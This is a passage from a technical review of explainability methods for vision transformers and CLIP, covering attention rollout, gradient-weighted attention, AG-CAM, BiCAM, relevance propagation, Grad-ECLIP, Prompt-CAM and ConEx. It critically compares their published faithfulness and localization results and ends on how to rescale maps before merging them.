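Patch 2 now has a weight of 0.33 and patch 1 has 0.28, instead of 0.6 and 0.2, mainly because the class token had already attended substantially to patch 1 in the first layer.

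On the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation with the blanking test from 0.29 to 0.71. For a larger text model trained to classify sentiment, Abnar and Zuidema used input gradients as the reference, and rollout raised the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.13. Neither experiment involved images.

Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the class. It also assumes that every head matters equally and that the residual connection always carries exactly half of the information. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout closely reflects how a transformer routes information, but acknowledges that it does not discriminate between classes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) more cautiously treats the result as propagation under rollout's own approximation, which may not match how the hidden states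 evolve. This second reading seems right. A rollout map can suggest which patches were able to reach the class token, but it does not show whether they helped the predicted class.

### Weighting attention with gradients

Gradients supply both the class and the value vectors. A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_i}\cdot v_j$$

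Multiplying the gradient by $A_{ij}$ estimates how much token $j$ adds to the score $S_c$ through that head. If the "cat" score rises by 0.5 per unit of the toy head's output, the three tokens contribute 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, so patch 1 now ranks above patch 2. If the "dog" score falls at the same rate, all three contributions become negative.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, build a map from these products. They set negative products to zero, average over the $H$ heads, and accumulate over the layers from first to last:

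$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\big)^+, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. The map is the class token's row of the final $R$, without the class token's own entry. As in rollout, each update multiplies $R$ by $I + \bar{A}$, but a head now contributes only to the extent that it raises the target score.

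Their 2020 method is similar but replaces $A_h$ in the product with a relevance value propagated backwards from the class score. Later papers often use this method as their "LRP-based" (layer-wise relevance propagation) baseline.

Multiplying small values across layers makes them shrink. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found that one rollout-style method produced maps that were almost entirely zero on a ViT-Base, although the 2021 update of Chefer and colleagues did not have this problem on any model they tested. They recommend adding up the maps from the middle of the network onward instead. They tested three plain vision transformers: EVA-Large, a ViT-Base with 8×8-pixel patches, and a ViT-Base trained on bone X-rays.

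### Attention-guided CAM

Leem and Seo (2024), in *Attention Guided CAM*, also add instead of multiplying. Their method, AG-CAM, uses only the class token's row in each head and layer. It weights the positive part of a gradient by the attention scores, much as Grad-CAM weights feature maps, and sums the results:

$$L^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(a_h^k\big)\odot\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha_h^{k,c}\big)$$

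The vector $a_h^k$ holds the class token's pre-softmax attention scores in head $h$ of layer $k$, and $\alpha_h^{k,c}$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the corresponding attention weights. The gradient excludes paths through later attention layers.

The method uses a sigmoid because the softmax exaggerates peaks, which often leaves rollout maps with a bright spot on a plain background. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 under the softmax but 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50 under the sigmoid. The sigmoid therefore spreads the map over more of the object, but it also gives a patch that received only 2% of the attention about half the top patch's multiplier.

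Leem and Seo argue that the map remains faithful because the gradients with respect to the two kinds of normalized scores are approximately equal. In their supplement, they reduce this to the claim that each token's correction factor is close to 1. For the scores above, the factor is about 6.5 for the first token and 0.06 for the third. The argument works when the scores are nearly even, because the factor is then roughly constant, but such scores have no peaks to remove.

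The better support for AG-CAM is empirical. On ImageNet with a ViT-Base, its intersection over union with the annotated boxes was 0.52, against 0.36 for rollout and 0.20 for the relevance-propagation baseline. In a deletion test, which compares removing the least important pixels first with removing the most important first, AG-CAM scored 0.369 and raw attention scored 0.190. Leem and Seo did not score the gradient term alone, so their comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from combining it with attention.

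Because AG-CAM uses only the class token's rows, it also can't trace information back through earlier layers. Suppose a patch of sky receives information about a bird in layer 3, and the class token attends to that patch in layer 10. AG-CAM credits the sky in layer 10 instead of tracing the information to the bird. Rollout and the update of Chefer and colleagues are meant to do that tracing.

### Keeping the negative evidence

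The methods above either ignore signs or discard negative values. BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, published in March 2026, keeps them. For each of the last 8 layers of a 12-layer model it computes

$$\text{mask}^{(l)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(V_h^{(l)}\,w_{c,h}^{(l)}\big)\odot\mathrm{softmax}\big(a_h^{(l)}/T\big), \qquad w_{c,h}^{(l)} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial o_{\text{cls},h}^{(l)}}$$

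and adds the masks without any ReLU. The temperature $T$ is 2, which softens the attention. With $T = 1$, the chain rule above makes each mask exactly the class token's row of gradient times attention, summed over heads. BiCAM is therefore closely related to the update of Chefer and colleagues. It keeps the sign, softens the attention, skips the first four layers, and adds layers where they multiply. A tester who merges the two maps should not treat them as independent evidence.

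Keeping negative values can change whether a patch counts for or against a class. If one head contributes +0.3 and another −0.5, clipping negative values to zero before averaging gives 0.15, while the signed sum is −0.2. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM's map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reverses this. A clipped map can't distinguish a zebra that counts against "tusker" from grass that is irrelevant to it. However, as Su and Luo note, the negative values show which small changes would lower the score, not what would happen if the zebra were absent.

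Su and Luo scored faithfulness on ImageNet by removing patches in both orders and subtracting the areas under the two curves:

| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
| Relevance-propagation baseline | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

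BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM comes entirely from the first column. It is slightly worse at finding the patches whose removal lowers the score most. Signed values may explain this pattern, because they rank evidence against the class as least important, and removing that evidence first should help keep the score up. No experiment in the paper tests this explanation, because none compares BiCAM with a clipped version of itself.

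All nine baseline numbers in this test match those of Leem and Seo to four decimal places, but Leem and Seo describe removing pixels, while Su and Luo describe removing 196 patches one at a time. If both descriptions are right, the table mixes results from two different tests, and a lead of 0.013 is too small to trust. The results on images with several objects are better evidence because their baseline numbers are new. BiCAM beat AG-CAM by 0.463 to 0.427 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and by 0.441 to 0.414 on COCO, another collection of everyday scenes.

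BiCAM's localization results depend heavily on the settings, which Su and Luo chose on VOC itself. With 8 layers and $T = 2$, the positive half of the map overlaps the target object by 0.370, against 0.356 for AG-CAM. Using all 12 layers lowers this to 0.284, and setting $T = 1$, which gives the attention the network actually uses, lowers it to 0.105. Faithfulness changes much less, and is higher with 12 layers (0.475) or $T = 3$ (0.490) than with the chosen settings. BiCAM therefore leads in localization only with those settings, but its lead in faithfulness on VOC looks fairly robust to these choices.

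It is also safer to separate the positive and negative values of a signed map before thresholding, as Su and Luo did on VOC and COCO. For ImageNet, they instead rescaled each whole map to the range 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. If the strongest negative and positive values are equal in magnitude, a patch with no evidence either way gets a value of exactly 0.5. This probably contributes to BiCAM's high recall (0.93) and low precision (0.59) on ImageNet.

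Su and Luo also propose using the negative values to detect adversarial attacks, since the ratio of positive to negative relevance rose under three kinds of attack. But they measure the rise against the clean original of the same image, which a defender normally doesn't have.

All of these comparisons use plain vision transformers. Su and Luo use ViT-B/16 for every score whose backbone they name. They show only example maps for DeiT-B and Swin-B.

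### Passing relevance through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes a different approach. It starts with the class score and hands it back layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. For a linear layer with outputs $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Attention needs further rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derive these rules in *AttnLRP*.

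For the product $O = AV$, their rule first divides the relevance of each output among the terms $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ that add up to it, then splits each share equally between the attention weight and the value:

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

In the toy head, the output is 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.6. If its relevance is also 1.6, the three attention weights receive 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, and the three values receive the same. The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. With $x_i$ as the scores that enter it and $s_i$ as the weights that leave it, the rule is

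$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

A second product rule splits the result between queries and keys, and relevance then flows back from both to the tokens. AttnLRP treats the denominator in layer normalization as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged.

The softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. In the toy example, where scores of 0, 0 and 1.1 produce the attention weights, the rule turns an incoming relevance of 0.8 into 0, 0 and −0.20. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, because a softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. But *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that the rule is the same as gradient times input at that layer. It therefore shares that method's known weakness of giving different relevances for inputs that produce the same output.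 Adding 1 to all three scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but raises the relevance of patch 1's score from 0 to 0.24.

The main alternative, CP-LRP, does not propagate relevance through the softmax. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons gradients are misleading in transformers. Their approach treats the attention weights as constants, so all relevance flows through the values, and the toy tokens receive 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. This explains the prediction given the attention pattern, but not the pattern itself. AttnLRP is meant to explain both.

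On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP's new attention rules improve only slightly on CP-LRP's. In a deletion test on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues scored AttnLRP at 6.19 and the original CP-LRP at 2.53, but AttnLRP also used a different rule for the linear layers, the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions and reduces noise. CP-LRP with the γ-rule scored 6.06, so the γ-rule accounts for 3.53 of the 3.66-point difference and the attention rules for 0.13.

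Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found that the softmax rule preserved 0.29 of the total relevance, while using the value path alone preserved 0.82. The softmax rule localized better on a ViT-B, however, so a tester has to choose between better localization and a map that sums more closely to the score. *Revisiting LRP* points to another loss of relevance in earlier rules, which ignore the share that belongs to positional encodings.

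### Where each method is defined

Each method needs something that only some backbones have:

| Method | What it needs | Swin | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | attention matrices over all tokens, class token | undefined | undefined |
| Chefer update | the same, plus gradients | needs a substitute for the class-token row | undefined |
| AG-CAM | class-token rows, gradients | needs a substitute for the class-token row | undefined |
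| BiCAM | class-token rows, values, gradients | adapted version, example maps only | undefined |
| AttnLRP | a rule for every operation | rules missing | rules missing |

All five methods need attention layers, so they work on ViT-B/16 but not on ResNet-50. They also work on CLIP if its image encoder is a plain vision transformer, but rollout gives the same map for every text prompt because it doesn't use the score.

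Rollout and AttnLRP fail on Swin for different reasons. Rollout needs a full attention matrix, which Swin lacks because it computes attention within windows. One could place the window matrices in a larger matrix, add a step for each token merge, and average over the final tokens in place of a class-token row, but that would be a new method whose choices would need justification. BiCAM's version for Swin, which uses the pooled output of the last two stages, is likewise a new method.

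AttnLRP has no published rules specific to merging tokens, shifting windows or the denominator of linear attention, though people can derive them. Software that falls back on ordinary gradients for these steps may return a map without any warning. Nishankar and colleagues tried this on five hierarchical backbones while developing HiLRP and found that the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. It falls to zero because a normalization layer returns the same output when all its inputs are multiplied by the same positive number, and for any function $f$ with that property, $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i = 0$. Positive and negative relevance then cancel, but the map still has a brightest point, so it can do well on a localization test. A tester should therefore add up the relevance and compare it with the class score before using the map.

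HiLRP fills the gap with separate rules for four types of operation: linear maps, products of two activations, normalizations, and rearrangements of tokens. It holds attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does, and covers Swin and EfficientViT. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues for the same general strategy because rules for basic operations carry over to new architectures, unlike rules for modules. HiLRP's results on Swin should have their own row in a comparison rather than be reported as AttnLRP results.

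In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout and AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, so 14 of the 104 combinations of method and backbone are empty. Either method's average over backbones is just its ViT-B/16 score, and ranking it against averages over all eight backbones would be misleading.

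## Guiding a map with prompts

Papers on saliency maps use "prompt" for a sentence given to CLIP's text encoder, for vectors trained along with a classifier, and for a phrase given to a segmentation model. The sentence sets the target score, and the trained vectors produce a new classifier. The segmentation phrase changes neither the score nor the classifier, but it brings in knowledge of objects that the classifier may not have. A tester therefore has to check whether each prompt-guided map still explains the classifier under test.

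### Tracing a sentence back to patches

Any gradient method can use CLIP's image–text similarity as its target score, but methods built for ordinary classifiers often do badly. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that Grad-CAM on CLIP's ViT-B/16 highlighted points unrelated to the text. Attention-based maps were confusing because the attention is extremely sparse.

Their own method, Grad-ECLIP, begins where the similarity is computed and works backwards. CLIP's image embedding depends only on the final class token. In the last layer, that token receives an attention output $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight of patch $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector. Zhao and colleagues treat the projections after this point as linear, which splits the similarity $S$ into one contribution per layer, and they keep only the last layer's contribution. Patch $i$ then receives

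$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the channels of the value vector. If $\lambda_i$ were the attention weight $a_i$, this would be gradient times attention for the class token's row, which is also the core of BiCAM. Grad-ECLIP instead takes the raw query–key scores and rescales them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

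The rescaling spreads the map over more patches, but it can reorder them. In the toy attention head from the previous section, patch 1 had a raw score of 0 and patch 2 had 1.1. With the real attention weights, their contributions to the "cat" score were 0.4 and 0.3. With the rescaled weights, they become 0 and 0.5, so the patch that contributed most disappears from the map. A real image has 196 patches and only the lowest-scoring one drops to zero, but the rescaled weights still differ from those the network used.

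Grad-ECLIP also computes the map using a single head in the attention layer instead of the original 12. Zhao and colleagues show that maps made with the original heads include more of the object's surroundings, and they prefer the cleaner single-head version. But the original network may well use those surroundings. Strictly, the map explains a slightly altered CLIP, so tests are needed to show how well it explains the original.

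CLIP Surgery, introduced in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), uses no gradients. It compares the text embedding with a local embedding of each patch and displays the similarities as a map. In unmodified CLIP, background patches can match a text better than the object does, so the method alters the architecture that produces the patch embeddings. A second correction, feature surgery, removes a component shared by the similarities for different texts and leaves the top-ranked class unchanged. Zhao and colleagues object that such a map uses only the forward pass. A patch may closely resemble a boat even though the class token took almost nothing from it, so the patches that match the word may not be the ones that produced the score.

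Their tests on ViT-B/16 mostly support this objection. Insertion measures how much CLIP's accuracy recovers as the top-ranked pixels reappear, and deletion measures how much accuracy remains as they disappear. The first three columns below use ImageNet class names as text. The fourth repeats the test with full COCO captions and is scored by how well CLIP finds the right image. The last two use outlined ImageNet objects.

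| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference | Difference, captions | Peak falls on object | Overlap with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.342 | −0.074 | −0.069 | 0.185 | 0.125 |
| Chefer update | 0.361 | 0.336 | 0.025 | −0.017 | 0.471 | 0.089 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.334 | 0.285 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.404 | 0.248 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.383 | 0.312 | 0.070 | −0.037 | 0.576 | 0.347 |
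| Grad-ECLIP | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.137 | 0.033 | 0.890 | 0.287 |

MaskCLIP also compares patch values with the text. CLIP Surgery ties with Grad-ECLIP on insertion but does much worse on deletion. Zhao and colleagues attribute the deletion result to its nearly uniform values across the object, which mean that the most important pixels aren't removed early. CLIP Surgery's map also covers more of the object, although the map's peak falls outside the object more often. It ranks second of these five methods with class names but fourth with captions, so the kind of text can change a ranking on a single backbone.

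Removing the spatial weights $\lambda_i$ lowers Grad-ECLIP's difference only from 0.137 to 0.118, so most of its lead comes from the gradients and values. Adding earlier layers makes it worse, and on captions the difference falls from 0.033 with the last layer alone to −0.147 with all 12. AG-CAM and BiCAM, by contrast, both add up many layers, so a layer rule used for an ordinary ViT may not suit CLIP.

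Zhao and colleagues report very small p-values for most of these leads, but their tests pair the steps of two curves instead of pairing images. Neighbouring steps on a curve are far from independent, so the p-values are too small. The paper gives only example maps for CLIP with a ResNet-50. That network differs from the ResNet-50 described earlier because CLIP replaces the final averaging with an attention layer, and Grad-ECLIP takes its map from that layer.

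### How wording changes the question

On the same photograph, Grad-ECLIP highlights a person's hands for the prompt "holding" and the legs for "standing". Both maps can be right, because each explains the score for a different prompt. Using the predicted class instead of the correct class in the prompt lowers Grad-ECLIP's difference score from 0.137 to 0.113.

A map for a phrase can mark an object that the phrase describes wrongly. Given a photograph of horses, none of them white, CLIP's map for "white horse" marks the horses, while the map for "white" marks nothing. Zhao and colleagues added the maps for single words on 60 images and compared the sum with the map for the phrase. The average cosine similarity was 0.975 for adjectives that fitted the image and 0.948 for those that did not. They conclude that CLIP adds concepts together. However, taking the maximum of the two maps instead of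 the sum gave 0.962 and 0.932, so the evidence for addition in particular is weak. There is stronger evidence that a map doesn't show whether its phrase fits the image, since CLIP's score for a mismatched phrase also stayed close to its score for the noun alone.

Some words do little to guide the map to the intended object. On 50 computer-generated images of simple objects, the maps for colour words had a cosine similarity of 0.67 with the correct objects, compared with 0.46 for size words and 0.28 for location words such as "left". Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in CLIP. The low scores could also occur if CLIP processed the words correctly but the maps failed to show it, though the maps' good deletion scores make the first explanation more plausible.

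The formula for $H_i$ can also show which evidence favors one prompt over another. A map for "boat" shows what raises the similarity to "boat", including evidence that raises the similarity to "ship" just as much. Before the ReLU, the map is linear in the normalized text embedding, because the gradient is linear in it and $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ don't depend on the text. Subtracting the "ship" map from the "boat" map before applying the ReLU therefore gives a map of the difference between the two scores, which determines the choice between them.

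*TextCAM* (2025) adds text only after the map is finished, by attaching descriptions to a class activation map. The descriptions may help a reader, but the map itself is made without a text prompt, so it needs no separate test.

### One learned prompt per class

The prompts in Prompt-CAM contain no words. Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-CAM*, wanted to find the traits that separate similar species, such as the red patch on the wing of a red-winged blackbird. They take a frozen vision transformer and add one trainable vector for each class to the tokens that enter the last layer. The prompt for class $c$ attends to the patches much as a class token would and leaves the layer as a vector $z^c$. A single trained vector $w$, shared by all classes, turns it into a score:

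$$s_c = w\cdot z^c$$

Training adjusts $w$, the class prompts, and other prompts in the earlier layers that aren't tied to any class. Each attention head gives one map for class $c$, which is the attention from that class's prompt to the patches.

This deals with a defect of raw attention, which is the same for every class. Chowdhury and colleagues explain the change with a simplified layer that has one head and no residual connection or feedforward part:

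$$\text{ordinary: } s_c = \sum_j a_j\,(w_c\cdot v_j) \qquad\qquad \text{Prompt-CAM: } s_c = \sum_j a^c_j\,(w\cdot v_j)$$

An ordinary classifier uses one set of attention weights $a_j$ for all classes and distinguishes classes through the weights $w_c$. In the simplified Prompt-CAM, classes can differ only in their attention weights, so those weights must reflect the evidence that separates the classes. In the real layer, the prompt also passes through the residual connection and the feedforward part, where it can affect the score in ways that the map doesn't show. The map, like any map of raw attention, also leaves out the factor $w\cdot v_j$.

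Intervening on the attention heads gives better evidence. For a correctly classified image, the method blurs one head by spreading its attention uniformly over the patches, then recomputes the score. It keeps blurring the least important remaining head until the prediction changes. According to the supplement to *PROMPT-CAM*, about four of the 12 heads capture the critical traits for most of the 200 bird species in the CUB photograph dataset.

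But the classifier these heads belong to is new. The usual way to classify with a frozen backbone is a linear probe, which trains a linear layer on the class token. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two in January 2025, using DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. The supplement to the version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, lists higher figures for Prompt-CAM on the same backbone:

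| Accuracy with DINO (%) | Birds-525 | CUB | Stanford Dogs | Oxford Pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 98.1 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Prompt-CAM, January version | 97.4 | 71.9 | 77.0 | 87.6 |
| Prompt-CAM, CVPR supplement | 98.2 | 73.2 | 81.1 | 91.3 |

The supplement's text still gives 71.9% for CUB, so the exact loss of accuracy is uncertain. By the January figures, at least 6.7% of CUB's test images are classified correctly by the linear probe but not by Prompt-CAM. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute such errors to hidden or badly lit traits, and suggest that the linear probe succeeds on these images by using body shape, pose and background. If that is right, the two classifiers use different evidence, and Prompt-CAM's map of a wing patch would not reliably show why the linear probe recognised the bird.

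The same problem affects the faithfulness results. On CUB with DINO, Prompt-CAM scored 0.61 on insertion and 0.09 on deletion. The best competing method, Layer-CAM, scored 0.54 and 0.13, and Grad-CAM scored 0.52 and 0.16. But the competing methods' maps explain the linear probe. Insertion and deletion curves depend on the classifier as well as the map, since one classifier may lose confidence sooner than another when pixels are removed. A fair test would compute Grad-CAM and Layer-CAM on the prompted classifier and score all the maps on that classifier.

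One result weakly suggests that Prompt-CAM's maps are faithful to the prompted classifier. When Chowdhury and colleagues removed the red patch from a picture of a red-winged blackbird, the map no longer marked that spot and the prediction changed to bronzed cowbird. This is the right kind of test, but it covers only one image.

Prompt-CAM also runs on DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and on BioCLIP, a CLIP model trained on images of living things. Its accuracy on CUB is 74.1% with DINOv2 and 84.0% with BioCLIP. Example maps from all three backbones mark similar traits, but the insertion and deletion scores are only for DINO, and all three backbones are plain vision transformers. Anyone willing to deploy the prompted classifier gets a built-in explanation. But Prompt-CAM is a different model from an existing classifier under audit, so comparisons that hold the classifier fixed should exclude it.

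### Concepts from a segmentation model

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds a saliency map out of named parts, such as a hornbill's yellow beak, without changing the classifier. GPT-4o, a language model, lists visual attributes for each class. GroundedSAM, which outlines whatever a phrase describes, then searches the class's photographs for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute as a concept if GroundedSAM finds it in at least 15% of the photographs and the outlines meet a 20% threshold for overlap with the whole object. This leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

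Next, ConEx works out how the classifier represents each concept. It passes 100 segments that show the concept and 100 segments of other concepts through the classifier, masking everything outside the segment, and subtracts the two averages of the resulting features. Averaging the difference over positions leaves one weight $u^k_h$ for concept $k$ in each feature channel $h$. For a new image with feature maps $A^h$, the concept map is

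$$M_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h u^k_h A^h\Big)$$

rescaled and capped at 1. This has the form of a class activation map, with concept weights in place of class weights. It shows where the classifier's features resemble a yellow beak, whether or not the beak affects the prediction.

The class enters through layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives a relevance map $R^c_h$ for each channel. ConEx multiplies the two, then weights each concept by the share of the class probability $p_c$ that is lost when it blacks out the concept's region:

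$$C_k = M_k\odot\sum_h \mathrm{ReLU}(u^k_h)\,R^c_h, \qquad \text{map} = \sum_k \frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)}\,C_k$$

Suppose a cell on a boat's hull has a concept value of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.5, and blacking out the hull removes 30% of the probability. The cell receives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. A cell on the water that matches none of the boat's concepts receives zero, even if its relevance is high.

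ConEx doesn't use GroundedSAM after the concept vectors are built. It locates each concept using the classifier's own features, so it doesn't simply cut a map to the outline of the object. The segmentation model and the language model determine which concepts the map can contain.

Elisha and colleagues tested the maps on three convolutional backbones. Each cell gives insertion, then deletion, on a scale of 0 to 100 for ImageNet:

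| Backbone | Grad-CAM | IIA | ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.81 / 12.74 | 58.03 / 9.53 | 59.11 / 8.49 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.12 / 12.51 | 58.76 / 9.62 | 59.32 / 8.33 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 54.23 / 12.96 | 58.12 / 9.35 | 58.77 / 8.44 |

IIA, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, is the strongest of the eight methods compared with ConEx. ConEx also beats it on CUB and Stanford Dogs with all three backbones, by 0.48 to 1.34 points on insertion and 0.41 to 1.43 on deletion. ConEx's nine small leads are better evidence together than any one alone, although the tables give no error bars.

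ConEx's lead depends on the concept list. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, raising both thresholds to 40% lowered insertion to 57.41 and raised deletion to 10.59. Lowering them to 5% and 10% gave 56.81 and 11.82. Both results are worse than IIA's. The thresholds in use are the ones that gave the best insertion and deletion scores, so ConEx may not keep its full lead on a new dataset unless the tester tunes them again.

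Elisha and colleagues also replaced relevance propagation with other attribution methods, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet. SHAP, in this table, is a method that estimates Shapley values:

| Attribution method | Alone | Inside ConEx |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 / 15.49 | 56.99 / 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 / 12.68 | 58.68 / 8.92 |
| IIA | 58.39 / 9.48 | 58.96 / 8.65 |
| Relevance propagation | no figures | 59.21 / 8.34 |

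All three methods improve inside ConEx. SHAP, the weakest, improves most, gaining 9.45 points on insertion, while IIA gains 0.57. The spread between the methods shrinks from 10.85 points to 1.97, so the insertion score seems to depend mostly on the concept maps and their weights rather than on the attribution method. Replacing the relevance map with a constant would test this, but the ablation doesn't include that comparison. It also doesn't include relevance propagation alone, so how much ConEx improves on its own relevance component is unknown.

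FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, offers a cleaner test because researchers can remove a wing or a beak and leave the rest of the picture normal. Its correctness score compares the importance a map gives each part with the drop in the logit when that part is removed. ConEx scored 0.64 and the next best method 0.61. The score runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means no relationship, so 0.64 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.28. For its concepts, ConEx also received the same five bird parts that the test removes.

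ConEx produces these saliency maps only for convolutional networks. For ViT-B and ViT-S, it produces concept vectors, which can indicate that "blue eyes" matter for huskies in general, but not maps of particular images. Elisha and colleagues argue that self-attention mixes neighbouring concepts too thoroughly for their method to separate them. Extending ConEx to ViT-B/16 would require a new way to localize concepts, and its leads on three convolutional backbones are not evidence that such a version would work.

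### Outside knowledge of objects

Prompted segmentation can make a map look right for reasons unrelated to the classifier, because GroundedSAM recognises hulls and beaks whether or not the classifier does, and people expect to see them marked. This could happen in ConEx with the Fisher vector classifier from the first section, which recognised boats largely by the water. If the concepts for "boat" are hull, mast and sail, the final map cannot mark the water. The weights for hull and sail might be tiny, because blacking them out hardly changes the probability. But software usually rescales a map for display, which makes a map with a maximum of 0.01 look the same as one with a maximum of 1.

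ConEx's filter makes this more likely, since it selects concepts that cover the object. Elisha and colleagues count the exclusion of spurious correlations as a strength of their maps. Excluding them would be a strength in a classifier, but in an explanation it can hide the fault that the user was looking for.

Deletion tests can check whether a map reflects the classifier, wherever the idea to look there came from. If removing the marked pixels lowers the classifier's score faster than removing the pixels marked by Grad-CAM, the map has marked something the classifier uses. ConEx passes this test on every backbone and dataset that Elisha and colleagues tried. Outside knowledge can also make a map more faithful. *AttributionLab* (2023) tested LIME in a controlled setting where the right attribution is known. LIME scores each region of an image as one feature, so it does better when the region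 acts as one. With regions from SAM, the segmentation model inside GroundedSAM, LIME passed at both settings tested. With each of two older segmentation algorithms, it failed at one of the settings.

This reply is strong but not conclusive. Most accurate classifiers rely on the object to some extent, so an outline of the object drawn without using the classifier would probably do reasonably well on a deletion test. ConEx also has an advantage on this test because it weights concepts by how much the probability drops when their regions are blacked out, which is close to what the test measures. That can't fully explain its lead, though, because two competing methods, RISE and Score-CAM, also probe the classifier with masked images and still score lower.

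*Less is More* (2025) makes a more careful comparison using LIMA, a method that looks for a small set of regions sufficient for a prediction. It keeps the objective and the search fixed and changes only the regions, which are either SAM's segments or superpixels, patches of similar colour that can be found without any knowledge of objects. SAM's segments do better when they isolate the object or an informative part of it. In other cases, superpixels reach a high score with fewer regions. The classifier's evidence evidently doesn't always follow object boundaries, so any method that uses prompted segments should also be run with superpixels.

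That comparison shows how much the segments contribute, but not how much of the final map depends on the classifier. To measure that, the tester can replace the classifier with an unrelated or untrained one and keep the images, prompts, segments and combination rule the same. ConEx would have to rebuild its concept vectors from the substitute's features. The tester then scores the original map and the substitute's map by deletion on the original classifier. Suppose that Grad-CAM scores 0.50 and the original prompted map 0.62, where higher is better, for a lead of 0.12. If the substitute's map scores 0.58, then 0.08 of that lead was achievable without the original classifier. If it scores only 0.45, outside knowledge alone doesn't explain the lead.

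If the substitute is an untrained copy of the same network, its features hardly respond to hulls or sails and its probability drops are close to noise, so ConEx may fail on it simply because its weights are meaningless. A network trained on other labels, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, is a harder control because its features can pick out many of the same objects even though its decision has nothing to do with boats. Elisha and colleagues report neither control. An even easier check is to score GroundedSAM's outline of the whole object as if it were a saliency map. If a prompted map can't beat that outline, using the classifier has added nothing.

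## Merging several maps into one

To merge component maps, a tester has to put them on a common scale and then choose a rule for combining their values at each pixel. Some methods already described do this merging internally. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies two signals, and ConEx multiplies a concept map by a relevance map. Most of the methods below start from finished maps, so the tester has to choose how to scale them.

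### Putting maps on one scale

Attribution methods return values of very different sizes. In *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Mahlau and Nolde (2022) combined seven maps of a ResNet-18, including SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and PolyCAM. PolyCAM multiplies activations and can return very large values, while SmoothGrad's gradients are mostly close to zero, so PolyCAM dominated the result when they averaged the raw maps.

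There are two common ways to rescale a map $e$:

$$e_{\text{min-max}} = \frac{e - \min(e)}{\max(e) - \min(e)}, \qquad e_z = \frac{e - \mu(e)}{\sigma(e)}$$

Min–max scaling is sensitive to outliers. Suppose a gradient map has values between 0 and 10, except for one pixel at 100. After scaling, every other pixel is at most 0.1, so averaging the map with a Grad-CAM map gives a result that follows Grad-CAM almost everywhere. The z-score uses the spread of all the pixels, so a single extreme value affects it much less.

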